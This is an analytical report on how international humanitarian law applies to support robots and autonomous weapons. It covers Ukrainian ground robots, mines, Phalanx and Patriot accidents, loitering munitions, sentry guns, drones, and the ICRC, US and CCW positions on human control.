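The enemy may attack a robot that carries shells to a gun, even though the robot itself attacks no one, because military supplies and the vehicles that carry them are military objectives. Robots that carry the wounded can have much stronger protection. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, the parties must respect and protect medical transports, which means they may not attack them or needlessly obstruct their work. Protocol I defines a medical transport as any means of transport assigned exclusively to medical transportation, permanently or temporarily, and controlled by a competent authority of a party to the conflict. A vehicle without a driver can meet this definition. Such a vehicle is protected even without a red cross, though the emblem helps the enemy to recognise it.

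The vehicle loses its protection if people use it for acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian function, though normally the enemy must first give a warning and time to comply. Medical staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. The treaties were written with human medics in mind, so it is unclear whether they would allow a small gun on an uncrewed stretcher for the same purpose. The robot would certainly lose its protection if it fired a machine gun at enemy positions.

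Armed forces also use the same robot to take ammunition forward and bring wounded soldiers back. On the way out, it is a military objective. On the way back, its owners could argue that they have temporarily assigned it to medical work alone, but an enemy drone operator sees the same unmarked machine on the same track. A wounded soldier on board is hors de combat, so nobody may target him, but an attack aimed at the robot could still harm him. The rule of proportionality mentions only harm to civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether attackers must also weigh harm to a wounded soldier.

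A force can avoid much of this uncertainty by reserving some robots for the wounded, marking them, and never loading them with ammunition or weapons. An inspector can check that a robot meets these rules before each journey, without software having to interpret anything. The rules leave fewer robots to carry supplies, and marking a robot makes it easier for an enemy who ignores the law to find. *Amended Protocol II* also bans booby-traps attached to medical transports, or to food or drink, so a force may not rig an evacuation robot or a load of rations to explode when an enemy soldier touches it.

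### Ground robots in Ukraine

Small attack drones have made the roads near the Ukrainian front so dangerous that lorries and ambulances often cannot use them. Soldiers used to carry supplies over the last stretch on foot, and ground robots have taken over much of this work. The defence ministry's monthly counts have risen quickly:

| Month | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 2,900 |
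| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

The 2025 figure comes from News Anyway, the figures for January to August from Censor.NET's *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026), and the October figure from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The January to August figures cover supply and evacuation, while the other two may include some combat missions. Units also earn points for each successful mission they log and can exchange them for equipment, so better record-keeping may explain part of the rise. But the number of units using ground robots also grew, from 117 to 230 by June, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026).

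Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that about 95% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks involve supply or evacuation and 2% involve combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. A robot made the 12-hour journey, about 12 kilometres each way, to fetch a wounded soldier. A drone hit it and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. Another soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back.

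Losing six machines to save one man is reasonable only if the machines have no crew, and this is the main humanitarian case for support robots. The case does not depend on autonomy, because a remote operator also stays out of danger, but a robot that can drive itself home is useful when jamming cuts the link to its operator.

### When a support robot carries a weapon

Armed forces have often put weapons on machines that began in support roles. The United States flew the Predator drone over the Balkans in the 1990s for surveillance. In February 2001 the US Air Force test-fired a Hellfire missile from one, and by that autumn armed Predators were in action over Afghanistan. SWORDS, an armed version of the tracked TALON bomb-disposal robot, could carry a machine gun or a heavy rifle. Marchant and colleagues write that three of these had served in Iraq for over a year by April 2008. According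 to Bidochko, Ukrainian forces landed a ground robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Kinburn Spit in July 2026, and it engaged targets on shore. News Anyway reports that developers increasingly treat a ground robot as a general carrier to which they can add missiles, mortars or radar.

These cases show that arming a support robot may take little more than a mount and a control link. They do not show that autonomy follows, because people decided when the armed Predators would fire and operated the Ukrainian robot's gun remotely. But a cargo robot's sensors and navigation software are also useful for finding targets, so they reduce the work needed to turn it into an autonomous weapon.

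The result of the legal test changes once a robot has a gun it can fire at the enemy. A state bound by Article 36 should then review the armed version as a new weapon, even if it has used the unarmed one for years. Marchant and colleagues doubt that regulators should focus on the technology, and argue that a lethal robot differs from others mainly in what people intend to do with it. The Geneva description relies instead on what the system can do, whatever its main purpose. Capability is easier to check than intent, but it can change after the legal review if a unit adds a gun in a workshop near the front.

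Because a robot has no life to protect, one possible rule is that it should fire only to protect people, or not at all. The first option is persuasive when no one is aboard the robot. A soldier may shoot a man who runs at him with something in his hand, because the soldier could die if he waits. If the man runs at a cargo robot with no one aboard, waiting risks at most the loss of the robot, and he may turn out to be a villager with a torch. A fixed rule against firing to save the machine requires no judgement about the man.

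Allowing a robot to fire in defence of people would again require it to make difficult judgements. In a story retold by Marchant and colleagues, a bartender points a finger like a gun at a customer to scare away his hiccups, and a sentry robot takes the gesture for a threat and shoots the bartender. To protect the right person, the robot would have to understand what the bartender meant, which is no easier than recognising direct participation in hostilities. An officer could also broaden the exception by arguing that defending a robot carrying ammunition protects the troops at the front who would otherwise run out.

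A complete ban on firing removes these problems, but it is much stricter than IHL, which allows attacks on enemy combatants even when they pose no immediate threat. Enemy troops who knew of the ban could walk up to a supply robot and take it, along with its load and radio. For most support work this is a tolerable loss, since the robot could erase its data and shut down. An evacuation robot is different because its passenger could be captured or killed. Even then, adding a gun might make matters worse because the robot could lose its legal protection.

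A force that wants the ban to last can build the robots without a weapon mount or a firing circuit. Software that forbids firing works only until someone changes it, but adding a circuit takes tools and parts, and an inspector can see whether anyone has done so.

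## Armed roles, from missile defence to attacks on people

An armed machine can follow its rules exactly and still kill people whom the law protects. The likelihood of this depends on four variables: the type of target, how often civilians come within reach, how long and over what area the weapon operates, and whether a person can intervene. A rough formula shows how they combine:

Civilians attacked by mistake = civilian entries per day × days in operation × share of entries that trigger an attack × (1 − share of those attacks that a person stops)

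A larger area means more entries. The type of target mainly affects the third term, since a weapon that reacts only to objects flying at missile speed will not react to a farmer. The formula is useful for comparing roles, but it cannot replace the legal tests because it leaves out soldiers who have surrendered and doesn't measure proportionality.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, built similar variables into exercises for governments. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*, describe battles in a fictional war and a later insurgency, and suggest how commanders might use autonomous weapons in them. Each scenario has favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of conditions such as civilian presence and intelligence quality. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026)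 counts 43 scenarios and says they contain legal questions but no answers, so the answers suggested below are not UNIDIR's.

### Mines

An ordinary anti-personnel mine has one rule: explode when something presses on it hard enough. Many models need only a few kilograms, so a child can set one off as easily as a soldier can. The people who lay the mine have to make every legal judgement beforehand, and nobody can stop the explosion.

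There is no agreement on whether mines count as autonomous weapons. The US directive on autonomy in weapons excludes them, while the ICRC has treated them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Mines still provide the longest record of the effects of unsupervised weapons that attack whenever a fixed condition is met.

Suppose a civilian crosses a mined strip once every hundred days, and the mines are dense enough that one crossing in ten sets off a mine. The formula gives 0.03 casualties over 30 days and about seven over 20 years, though the real 20-year number would be lower if people learned to avoid the strip. The mines are as reliable in the twentieth year as in the first month, but the soldiers have left by then, so anyone who steps on one is likely to be a civilian.

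Recent casualty figures fit this pattern. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, including at least 5,078 civilians. Half of the civilians whose age group was known were children. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half to 1,602. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise to civilians returning after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. More civilians were walking near the same weapons. The totals also include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, so they overstate the harm from mines alone.

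The preamble of the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, cites the principle of distinction and the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Supporters argued that no instructions to soldiers could fix a weapon that reacts to any footstep and stays active long after a battle. They also questioned the mines' military value. A study that the ICRC commissioned in 1996 looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome.

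The convention covers mines designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". It does not cover a charge that a soldier watches and sets off by hand, even if it contains the same explosive and fragments. The states that joined therefore banned a way of triggering the weapon, in which the victim's movement replaces a soldier's decision. Anti-vehicle mines also fall outside the ban, as Delval and Rogers (2026) note in *Legality and Reality*. The triggering rule for these mines is somewhat more selective, because a person on foot is usually too light to set one off, but a loaded tractor or a bus is heavy enough.

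**Time limits.** The CCW's amended protocol on mines, which preceded the ban by a year, lets states use anti-personnel mines but limits how long some of them may remain dangerous. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* lists self-destruction and self-deactivation among the subjects of the technical annex. A mine self-destructs when a built-in mechanism blows it up, and self-deactivates when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out.

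No more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that forces scatter from aircraft or fire from artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With self-deactivation as a backup, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand, unless the force keeps them inside a marked, monitored and fenced area.

Engineers can test these fixed rules, which shorten how long a minefield is dangerous without requiring the mine to identify anyone. They do not protect a child who enters the field on the second day. A deactivated mine also looks like a live one, so people may still have to stay off the land until deminers have searched it.

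Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2025). Each took effect six months later. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty (*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). All five states are close to Russia, and Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs cites the country's defence needs in a worsening security environment (*Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028 (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026).

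Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty while at war with Russia, and it has since made and used new mines, including some that drones drop. Human Rights Watch argues that the treaty does not allow suspension, least of all during a war, and that Ukraine remains bound. The treaty's text supports this reading. If a state is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out, the withdrawal takes effect only once the war ends, and that rule would be pointless if the state could suspend the treaty instead.

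The five states that left still have to obey the general rules of IHL and the amended protocol, which all five have joined. A mined and fenced strip on an evacuated border would score much better on the formula than mines scattered around a village. But the fence has to survive shelling, and somebody has to maintain it for as long as the mines work. The 162 states still in the convention do not trust such fencing and upkeep enough to rely on them.

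**Mines at sea.** One UNIDIR scenario shows how little a modern minefield differs from an autonomous weapon. A navy wants to close a strait that both warships and merchant ships use. It can have autonomous vehicles lay mines there, or station autonomous weapons that attack ships entering a marked zone. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether being in the zone would be enough to make a ship a military objective. For a merchant ship it would not, since merely sailing through a strait makes no effective contribution to military action. The weapon's rule therefore has to test more than position, for example by matching the ship's sound and magnetic field to those of known enemy warships. In the scenario's adverse version, the library of these signatures is incomplete and merchant ships sound much like naval ones.

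The compendium also raises the question of whether Hague Convention VIII's rules on deactivation would apply to the autonomous weapons. The 1907 treaty requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and drifting ones to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A navy could apply the same limit by programming an underwater weapon to deactivate if it drifts out of its zone or loses contact, whether or not the treaty requires it.

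### Guns and missiles that defend ships and bases

A missile skimming the sea at the speed of sound may appear over the horizon less than two minutes before it hits a ship. Phalanx, the US Navy's last line of defence, is a radar-guided gun that fires in the final seconds before impact. In automatic mode, its computer checks whether an object is approaching, is moving at a speed within set limits, and could hit the ship. If all three are true, the gun fires thousands of rounds a minute until the radar no longer shows a threat.

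Three of the four variables favour lawful use. Few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at missile speed, the gun has a short range, and the crew can leave it on hold until they expect an attack. A missile also has no crew who might surrender. The fourth is weak, because a person who notices a mistake has only a second or two to act. The captain makes the important judgement earlier, when deciding whether to switch on automatic mode with friendly ships, helicopters or airliners nearby.

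Accidents have happened when that judgement, or the rule itself, left something out. During an exercise in 1989, the Phalanx on the USS El Paso destroyed a target drone, then fired again at the wreckage as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and four rounds hit the Missouri. In both cases the target matched the gun's criteria, which did not include what lay behind it. Excluding neighbouring ships from the firing arc would address this, but it would leave a gap through which a missile could come.

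Stray rounds can hit many more things on land than at sea. When the US Army put Phalanx guns around its bases in Iraq to shoot down mortar bombs and rockets, it used ammunition that explodes in the air if it misses, because solid rounds would have fallen on nearby towns.

#### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US missile system that protects a much larger area than Phalanx, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by features such as speed, height and flight path. In one mode the crew must approve each launch, and in another the system fires at objects it has classified as threats unless the crew stops it.

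On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's. The battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The classification criteria were too broad, because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had prepared them to react quickly and trust the system, and they had about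 a minute to decide. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that a commander ordered the battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

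The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and noted that the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units in the area, there may have been millions of occasions on which one of them observed a friendly aircraft. At an invented error rate of one in a million, two million such observations would produce two misclassifications on average. The classifier that worked well against a mass missile attack was therefore unsafe among many friendly aircraft, for the same reason that a 99% accurate classifier fails in a town with few combatants. The board recommended operating Patriot less automatically, with more oversight by the crew.

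A person approved the shot at the Tornado, but that did not prevent the mistake. The crew had no independent information to check the computer against, and almost no time to get any. IHL does not protect a force's own pilots from its own missiles, so these were not violations of distinction. But the same error could have brought down an airliner. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators said the crew had not realigned their radar after moving it, so the climbing airliner seemed to be coming from another direction. That crew also fired without the required approval.

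A UNIDIR scenario combines the difficulties of identifying a target and accounting for what lies below it. Fast drones fly low towards an airbase, and the defenders cannot tell which carry explosives and which only cameras. This hardly matters for distinction, because an enemy reconnaissance drone is also a military objective, but it matters for proportionality in the adverse version, where the drones are intercepted over a densely populated area and debris and missed shots will fall there. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask where the defence should engage the formation, and whether all of it or only parts of it are a military objective. A fixed rule could forbid firing while a drone is over the town and permit it over fields, unless the drone is about to reach the base. Somebody would still have to decide how much danger to the town is acceptable to save the aircraft on the runway.

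### Munitions that hunt radars

Israel's Harpy dives on any radar whose signal is not on its list of friendly ones. It can circle for hours, and it applies this rule over a much larger area and a longer time than Phalanx applies its own. The crew that launches it knows which area it will search and which signals it will look for, but may not know which radar it will strike or whether the area contains one. Harpy has no camera that would let an operator check the target. The same manufacturer's later Harop has one, which an operator can use to choose the target or call off the attack.

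The judgement left to people is mostly about the area. Over open sea or an emptied front line, an enemy military radar is a lawful target that usually has few civilians close to it. In a city, civilians may be much closer, as in UNIDIR's scenario of a missile launcher hidden among apartment blocks. The launcher's radar transmits briefly and moves between narrow streets. Its crew use signals that imitate civilian communications, and rooftop antennas transmit on overlapping frequencies. The attacker may engage only the positively identified launcher and has no authority to strike across the area.

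A munition that relies on the signal alone would satisfy that order only if the signal were unmistakable. Even then, the munition could not detect a school bus passing the launcher. The force could require a second sensor to confirm the launcher's shape or heat, and forbid an attack if the radar stopped transmitting before confirmation. Both conditions would make the weapon easier to evade. The commander in the scenario is under pressure because the launcher may soon move deeper into the city, where it will be harder to attack.

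There is little public information about how Harpy has performed in combat, so there is no good basis for estimating its error rate. Ordinary anti-radar missiles can go astray. In April 1999, a NATO aircraft fired one at a Yugoslav radar, but it hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of Bulgaria, which was not a party to the war. Nobody was hurt. That missile flew for minutes at most, towards a radar that had been threatening the aircraft. When a munition searches for hours, there is more time for the radar to move and for people to enter the area.

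### Sentry guns

South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin unveiled in 2006, closely resembles the sentry gun with which the question of lawful fixed rules began. It combines cameras, heat sensors and a machine gun, and Samsung designed it for the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between North and South Korea that almost nobody may enter. The gun can challenge an approaching person and ask for a password. Accounts of its autonomy conflict. An engineer on the project told IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a human should decide whether to shoot, but the magazine added that the robot had an automatic mode in which it could fire without a human decision. In 2010, when South Korea was testing the gun on the border, a Samsung spokesman said that it could not fire automatically, which would mean that the gun as deployed was not an autonomous weapon.

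In automatic mode, such a gun's rule would be roughly "fire at any person inside the zone who does not give the password or surrender". The rule assumes that fences and warnings have kept civilians out, which is usually correct in the Demilitarized Zone, but there are important exceptions. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the border at Panmunjom to defect while his own side shot at him. He was in uniform, moving fast, and unable to give a password.

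It is also uncertain whether IHL would govern a shooting there. An armistice has been in force since 1953, and a person who slips through a fence may not be taking part in any armed conflict. International human rights law generally permits officials to kill someone only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and crossing a line could never meet that test by itself. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that human rights law continues to apply in armed conflict, and that combining it with IHL may raise particular difficulties for autonomous weapons. A commander would therefore need two sets of rules for the gun, and would have to decide each night which one applied.

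There is no public record of an SGR-A1 shooting anyone. But even crude physical limits on automated guns can fail. At a South African army exercise in 2007, an automated anti-aircraft gun swung out of its safe arc and fired, killing nine soldiers. The official inquiry attributed the accident to a mechanical fault, although early reports had blamed the gun's computer.

An operator can intervene more easily with a sentry gun than with missile defence, because a person on foot takes minutes to cross a guarded strip. In that time the operator can look at the camera image and speak to the intruder. The usual military argument for automatic fire, that human operators are too slow, is therefore weak for sentry guns, except during a mass attack or when the link to the gun has failed.

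### Drones that finish an attack alone

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually depend on a radio link, which both sides jam. The interference often gets worse near the target, where the drone also flies lower and loses its line of sight to the operator. Manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance. The operator marks a vehicle on the video feed, and software then keeps that patch of the image centred and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the link is lost.

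In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The figures came from people in the Ukrainian defence sector, not a controlled trial, so they are better evidence of why forces want the technology than of how well it works.

The machine follows the rule "hit the object the operator marked". The operator has already judged whether the object is a lawful target and who is nearby, and loses the ability to call off the attack only in the last stretch of flight. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the facts have about as little time to change as they do during an artillery shell's flight. Used this way, the drone does not select its target, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and the legal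 case for it is about as strong as the case for a missile that locks on before launch.

The case changes if the software may select another target. Suppose smoke hides the marked lorry and the tracker switches to the ambulance behind it. A poorly designed tracker might do this without being programmed to, because the two vehicles look similar. Engineers can require the drone to crash in open ground or disarm itself if it loses the marked object, instead of searching for another. That protects the ambulance but wastes the drone, so a unit short of drones may prefer software that keeps searching.

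Ukraine's security service described a related arrangement after its attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. It said that some of the drones lost their signal, followed planned routes to bombers that people had chosen beforehand, and detonated on reaching them. Bombers parked on a military airfield are among the most suitable targets for a fixed rule because they are large, easily recognised and military by nature, with few civilians nearby.

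Other drones reportedly search for targets autonomously. In 2023 the makers of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told New Scientist that it could find and attack 64 types of Russian military equipment without an operator, and that forces had used it this way on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. These claims come from a manufacturer with a product to sell and a party to the war describing its enemy's weapon, and neither establishes what a particular drone selected in a particular attack.

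### The evidence of autonomous attacks on people

The most cited case comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported on fighting the year before, when forces allied to the Tripoli government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

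The panel's report is good evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya, but weak evidence for the claim in many news stories that one of them was the first machine to decide to kill a person. The report lists the Kargu-2 together with other loitering munitions and remotely piloted drones, so it is unclear which weapon struck which convoy. It says that the retreating forces suffered heavy casualties but does not attribute a death to a Kargu-2. A drone that can attack without a data link may have been finishing an attack on a target that an operator had marked, as in Ukraine. The manufacturer, STM, said in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, although its earlier advertising had mentioned an autonomous mode.

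More recent claims are broader but only slightly more specific. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. In a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published in November, Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn referred to growing reports of testing and deployment, but the statement names no incident. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, asserts that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities. The best-documented systems in Gaza, such as Lavender, do not fit the definition because they marked people whom officers then approved for attack. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report on the CCW conference of November 2026, more cautiously gives the activists'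 position as being that some forces have used drones that can strike independently in some instances, but nobody has introduced them widely.

Drones have probably already attacked people they selected themselves, given what manufacturers say they can do and how heavily both sides in Ukraine jam each other's signals. But a drone with terminal guidance leaves the same wreckage as one that selects its own victim, so only the software's records or the crew's testimony could show which was used. States that wanted to show they were complying with the law could keep those records and release them to investigators.

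#### A sniper in an apartment building

UNIDIR's scenario of a sniper in a city shows what an autonomous attack on a person would require. An insurgent is firing at a patrol from an upper floor in a neighbourhood where some residents remain. He shoots, pauses and moves. The patrol has orders not to fire across the area or attack any building not directly connected to him. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe three ways an autonomous weapon might help.

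The weapon could strike the sniper once someone has confirmed his position. In a favourable case, sound sensors and observers have identified the window he is firing from, and the rooms next to it are believed to be empty. The rule could then be to fire at that window within the next minute if the sensors detect another shot from it. If the shots stop, the weapon does not fire, so it would not endanger a family that returns to the room. This rule is strict, and a court might well accept it, but people have done nearly all the target selection.

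The weapon could also watch over soldiers as they approach, and attack anyone who threatens them. It would have to recognise a threat among residents looking out of windows or carrying things downstairs, with the soldiers close by. Muzzle flashes would again be the safest trigger, but the soldiers will be firing too, and the scenario lists hitting them as one of the risks.

The remaining option is to block the sniper's escape by attacking him or his accomplices in stairwells, on rooftops and in alleys. Residents fleeing the gunfire use the same routes. Once he has left his rifle behind, sensors cannot distinguish him from a neighbour unless a camera has followed him continuously from the window. A rule such as "attack any adult male leaving by the back stairs" would be easy to program but plainly unlawful. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the system would identify its target by biometrics,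 behaviour or both. Biometrics might confirm that he was on a list, but not that he had fired the shots. His behaviour would not distinguish him either, because everyone else would also be running down the stairs.

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and cases like the sniper's staircase make that proposal attractive. The window is a harder case for the proposal's supporters, because the rule there is narrow and the alternative may be firing a tank shell into the same building. But a soldier with a remotely controlled rifle could apply the same rule and also notice a child at the window.

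### The roles compared

The ratings below assume that the weapon works as designed and its users follow their orders. They are judgements about typical use, and one change in circumstances, such as an airliner near a warship, can reverse them.

| Role | Rule in the machine | Judgement left to people | Case for lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Explode under pressure or on contact | Where to lay it, how to keep civilians out, when to remove it | Unlawful for parties to the Ottawa Convention; weak elsewhere unless fenced, watched and short-lived |
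| Autonomous denial zone at sea | Attack ships in the zone that match a warship's signature | Where and how long to close the zone, how to warn shipping | Moderate with good signatures and diverted traffic; weak in a busy strait |
| Ship's defence gun (Phalanx) | Fire at fast objects on course to hit the ship | When to switch on automatic mode, which arcs to exclude | Strong at sea |
| Area missile defence (Patriot) | Engage objects whose flight matches a missile's | Which criteria and mode to use, how to keep track of friendly and civilian aircraft | Strong against a mass missile attack; weaker in shared airspace |
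| Anti-radar munition (Harpy) | Dive on a radar signal that is not friendly | Which signals to list, which area to search, who lives beside the radars | Strong at sea or over empty ground; weak in cities |
| Sentry gun in automatic mode | Fire at people in a closed zone who do not surrender or identify themselves | Whether the zone is really empty, whether the law of war applies | Weak to moderate, since an operator usually has time to decide |
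| Drone with terminal guidance | Hit the object that the operator marked | Whether the target is lawful and the harm acceptable | Strong, if the drone cannot choose a new target |
| Drone that searches for people | Attack people who match a profile | Whether everyone in the area who matches could lawfully be attacked | Very weak among civilians; doubtful elsewhere because of the wounded and those surrendering |

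## Limits that commanders and states place on autonomous weapons

A captain who keeps a Phalanx gun on hold until she expects a missile attack greatly reduces the chance that it will fire at an airliner, without changing its software. Commanders can restrict other autonomous weapons in the same way, by choosing a smaller area, a shorter mission or a type of target that civilians never own. They can tighten these limits within minutes, while engineers may need months to write and test a new software rule. But a commander under pressure can loosen the limits just as quickly. States disagree about which limits should be required for every armed force and which ones each force may choose for itself.

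### The Red Cross's prohibitions and limits

In May 2021 the ICRC asked states to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that goes on learning after launch would be hard to use under this rule, since its users cannot know what it will have learned. The ICRC also wanted to prohibit weapons that people design or use to apply force against persons. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed a combination of limits:

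- The weapon attacks only certain types of target, such as objects that are military by nature.
- People restrict how long it operates, over what area and on what scale, so that someone can judge the particular attack.
- People use it only in certain situations, such as where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Someone supervises it and can intervene or switch it off in time.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses the example of a civilian bus to explain the preference for objects that are military by nature. The bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops, but it may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank or a warship seldom changes status so quickly.

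According to a position paper by the ICRC (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The proposed limits would therefore not affect many current uses. The ICRC is concerned that forces have begun to loosen these constraints, and that swarms and AI-based targeting may weaken them further.

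Armed forces would give up more under the ban on targeting people. In its working paper, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them. But the ban would forbid some attacks that could be lawful, such as a shot at the one window from which a sniper is firing. In return, nobody would have to decide during a battle whether a given attack on people posed too much risk to those the law protects.

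The ban depends on what the weapon's sensors look for, so it would not cover a weapon that searches for tanks, even though a hit may kill the crew.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States relies on an internal procedure instead of a list of forbidden weapons. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Above all, the directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

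In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level may differ between weapons, between war at sea and in cities, and even between functions of the same weapon. People can exercise "judgment" by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if nobody controls it manually or approves the individual shots. A crew that switches Phalanx to automatic mode exercises judgment in this sense, as does an officer who releases a radar-hunting munition over a stretch of coast that she has studied.

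The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intend, and otherwise to stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts some weapons from this approval, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they engage only equipment such as missiles and drones. A weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs senior approval, but the directive does not forbid it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

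The US Department of Defense began calling itself the Department of War in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated on 26 March, states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. It adds that senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing any, but have said that it may have to if its competitors do.

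American diplomats also resisted stronger wording abroad. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute, describes consistent US opposition to fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The proposed phrase describes the attitude of the person who launches a weapon but does not require that person to be able to intervene afterwards.

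Under the Red Cross's approach, states would decide before any war that machines may not select people as targets. The US directive leaves that decision to officials who examine one weapon at a time. Their decision may fit the weapon better than a general ban would, because they can consider its test results and intended battlefield. But outsiders can rarely see the evidence, and a later administration can rewrite the directive without consulting Congress or other states.

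### The elements that the Geneva group adopted

The CCW group's report of 4 September 2026 contains "elements" that states could turn into a treaty or a political declaration, or leave unused. Delegations kept changing the wording until the final night, so the drafts of December 2025, July 2026 and 3 September are better evidence of what each clause is about than of how strong its final wording is.

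The GGE on LAWS draft of December prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The July draft contained this prohibition in paragraph 32, which Türkiye listed on the last day among the paragraphs that use the word "must". In a debate that the United Nations transcribed, Singapore insisted on the word "anticipated" because commanders are judged under the law by what they could expect, not by whether they predicted perfectly.

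The phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in December, but by the last day it had become "control and human judgment". Israel had argued that the earlier phrase suggested continuing human control over the system, and that people can also exercise judgement through its design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Human Rights Watch asked delegates to apply "human" to both nouns. With the new word order, a state could more easily describe a geographical limit in the software as control even if nobody is watching the weapon. This is not always worse for civilians, because a gun that cannot turn towards a village may protect it better than a tired operator would.

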